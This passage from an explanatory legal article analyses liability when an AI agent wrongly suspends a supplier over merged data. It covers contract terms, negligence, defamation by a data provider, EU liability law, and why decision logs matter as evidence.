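The last column favours the retailer, because the vendor could argue that the $80,000 is itself a consequential loss. If the retailer nevertheless expected to bear $70,000 of the loss from each wrongful suspension, and counted only its own losses, it would suspend a supplier only if the probability of guilt was above about 41 percent. That is better than the 17 percent threshold when it bears $20,000, but still far below the 75 percent threshold when the supplier's losses are counted too.

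The retailer would also have to prove what went wrong. Foley & Lardner lists four possible causes: the model's logic, the data, the configuration and a lack of oversight. In this case, the vendor could blame the merged file, the retailer's threshold and the lack of a manager. The retailer could reply that the software should have detected that the two companies had different addresses.

The firm advises manufacturers to settle some of this in advance. The contract can specify who checks the data and who bears the loss if the manual override is unavailable. It can also set a higher cap and require the vendor to cover claims by third parties. A small retailer may have trouble getting such terms from a large software company.

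If the retailer sued for negligence instead, its own carelessness could reduce the damages. The UK taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows a route planned by AI despite knowing it is dangerous. A retailer that knows 73 percent of its flags are false, and still lets them trigger suspensions, would be in a similar position.

Sometimes no single error is decisive. Suppose accurate data would have given Sunrise Apparel a score of 84, but three companies each made a careless error that added 5 points, for a total of 99. If any one company had avoided its error, the score would still have been 94, so each could say the suspension would have happened anyway. Yet one error alone would have produced a score of only 89, below the threshold. English law has an exception for such cases, called material contribution, which courts already use for industrial disease and medical negligence. The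 taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to harm caused by AI.

### Claims against the data provider

Sunrise Apparel probably has no contract with the company that merged the files. A negligence claim would also be difficult, because English law generally compensates purely financial loss only if the parties had a special relationship. Defamation may be more promising, since that company told its customers something false and damaging about Sunrise.

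The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar error in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit agency had told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, when one of the contractor's former employees had. The court upheld a $350,000 award, most of it punitive damages. A person rather than an AI agent made that mistake, and other courts may protect a provider that reports honestly to customers with a legitimate interest in the information.

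If an AI system wrote the false entry, someone must still count as its publisher for a defamation claim to succeed. The UK taskforce's test is whether a person participated in or authorised the publication. Mishcon de Reya explain that this is more likely if the person reviewed the output by hand or deliberately used AI to publish statements to the public as part of their business. A provider whose staff check entries may therefore be easier to sue over the errors they miss, though checking should also leave fewer errors. The retailer could also face a defamation claim if it passed its false suspicion on to other brands.

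The retailer's own claim against the provider depends mainly on their contract. If the provider promised only to pass on information from public sources, it may owe the retailer nothing for an incorrect entry.

### What EU liability law adds

The EU's new product liability directive makes it easier to claim compensation for defective products, including software, but it will not help Sunrise Apparel. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers damage to natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) summarises, so a company cannot claim. The directive also limits compensation to certain kinds of damage, such as injury and harm to private property. Its recitals state that purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself, so a self-employed tailor could not claim for lost orders either.

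The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive covered claims outside contract, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a firm's fault had caused the system's output. Without the directive, national law determines what a supplier must prove and which documents the supplier can demand.

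Sunrise Apparel probably lost little when the proposal was withdrawn. Its claim against the retailer is mainly contractual, and an agent that suspends companies would not normally count as high-risk, so the proposal's disclosure rule would not have applied. The proposal might have helped more against the vendor or the data provider. Even if a system was not high-risk, a court could have presumed causation if proving it would have been excessively difficult for the claimant.

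### Records that settle the dispute

The log the agent creates when it acts may become the main evidence in a dispute months later. An article on Mondaq advises companies to keep records of human reviews, approval thresholds, model tests and decisions that override the AI. Six details matter most when a suspension is disputed.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Version of the rule | Whether a laundry counted as a factory on that day |
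| Evidence the agent used | Whether the suspicion was reasonable at the time |
| Score and threshold | Whether the agent followed the retailer's settings |
| Action | Whether the agent blocked only new orders or also payments |
| Reviewer | Whether a person approved the action, and what that person saw |
| Time of each step | Whether the supplier's explanation arrived before the suspension |

*Moffatt* shows how missing evidence can weaken a defence. Air Canada relied on its terms and conditions but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. It also appears to have offered no evidence about who designed or programmed the chatbot, according to the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), so the tribunal had little basis for blaming another party.

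Suppose the contract lets the retailer suspend a supplier on reasonable suspicion. The retailer suspends Sunrise Apparel in March, and in November the supplier sues over the $80,000 of cancelled orders. In one version, the retailer has kept the full log, which shows that in March the data provider listed Sunrise Apparel and Sunrise Garments as one company at one address, and that a shipping document for the order named Sunrise Garments. The retailer had also tested the provider's data and found them reliable. A court could find the suspicion wrong but reasonable, in which case the supplier would recover nothing.

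In the other version, the agent did the same thing, but the vendor deleted the log after 90 days. The data provider has since separated the two files, and the vendor has updated the model, which now gives the same order a score of 60. The retailer can prove that it suspended the supplier, but not why. If the court requires the retailer to show that its suspicion was reasonable, it loses and pays the $80,000. It also can't establish whether the data or the model caused the error, so it may recover nothing from the vendor, even within the cap.

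A missing log would hurt the supplier instead if the contract gave the retailer sole discretion, because the supplier would have to prove that the retailer acted in bad faith or irrationally. In the United States and England, the supplier could at least demand relevant documents during the lawsuit, and a court might draw an unfavourable conclusion if the retailer destroyed them once it expected a claim.

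Keeping the log also carries a risk for the retailer, because it would help Sunrise Apparel win if the agent ignored a different address on the shipping document. But the retailer needs the log to correct the fault and to claim from the vendor, which may refuse to disclose how its software works. Foley & Lardner recommend a contract that guarantees access to decision logs and the vendor's cooperation with audits. The retailer would be safer still if it stored its own copy of each log from the start, since it may later face the vendor in court.
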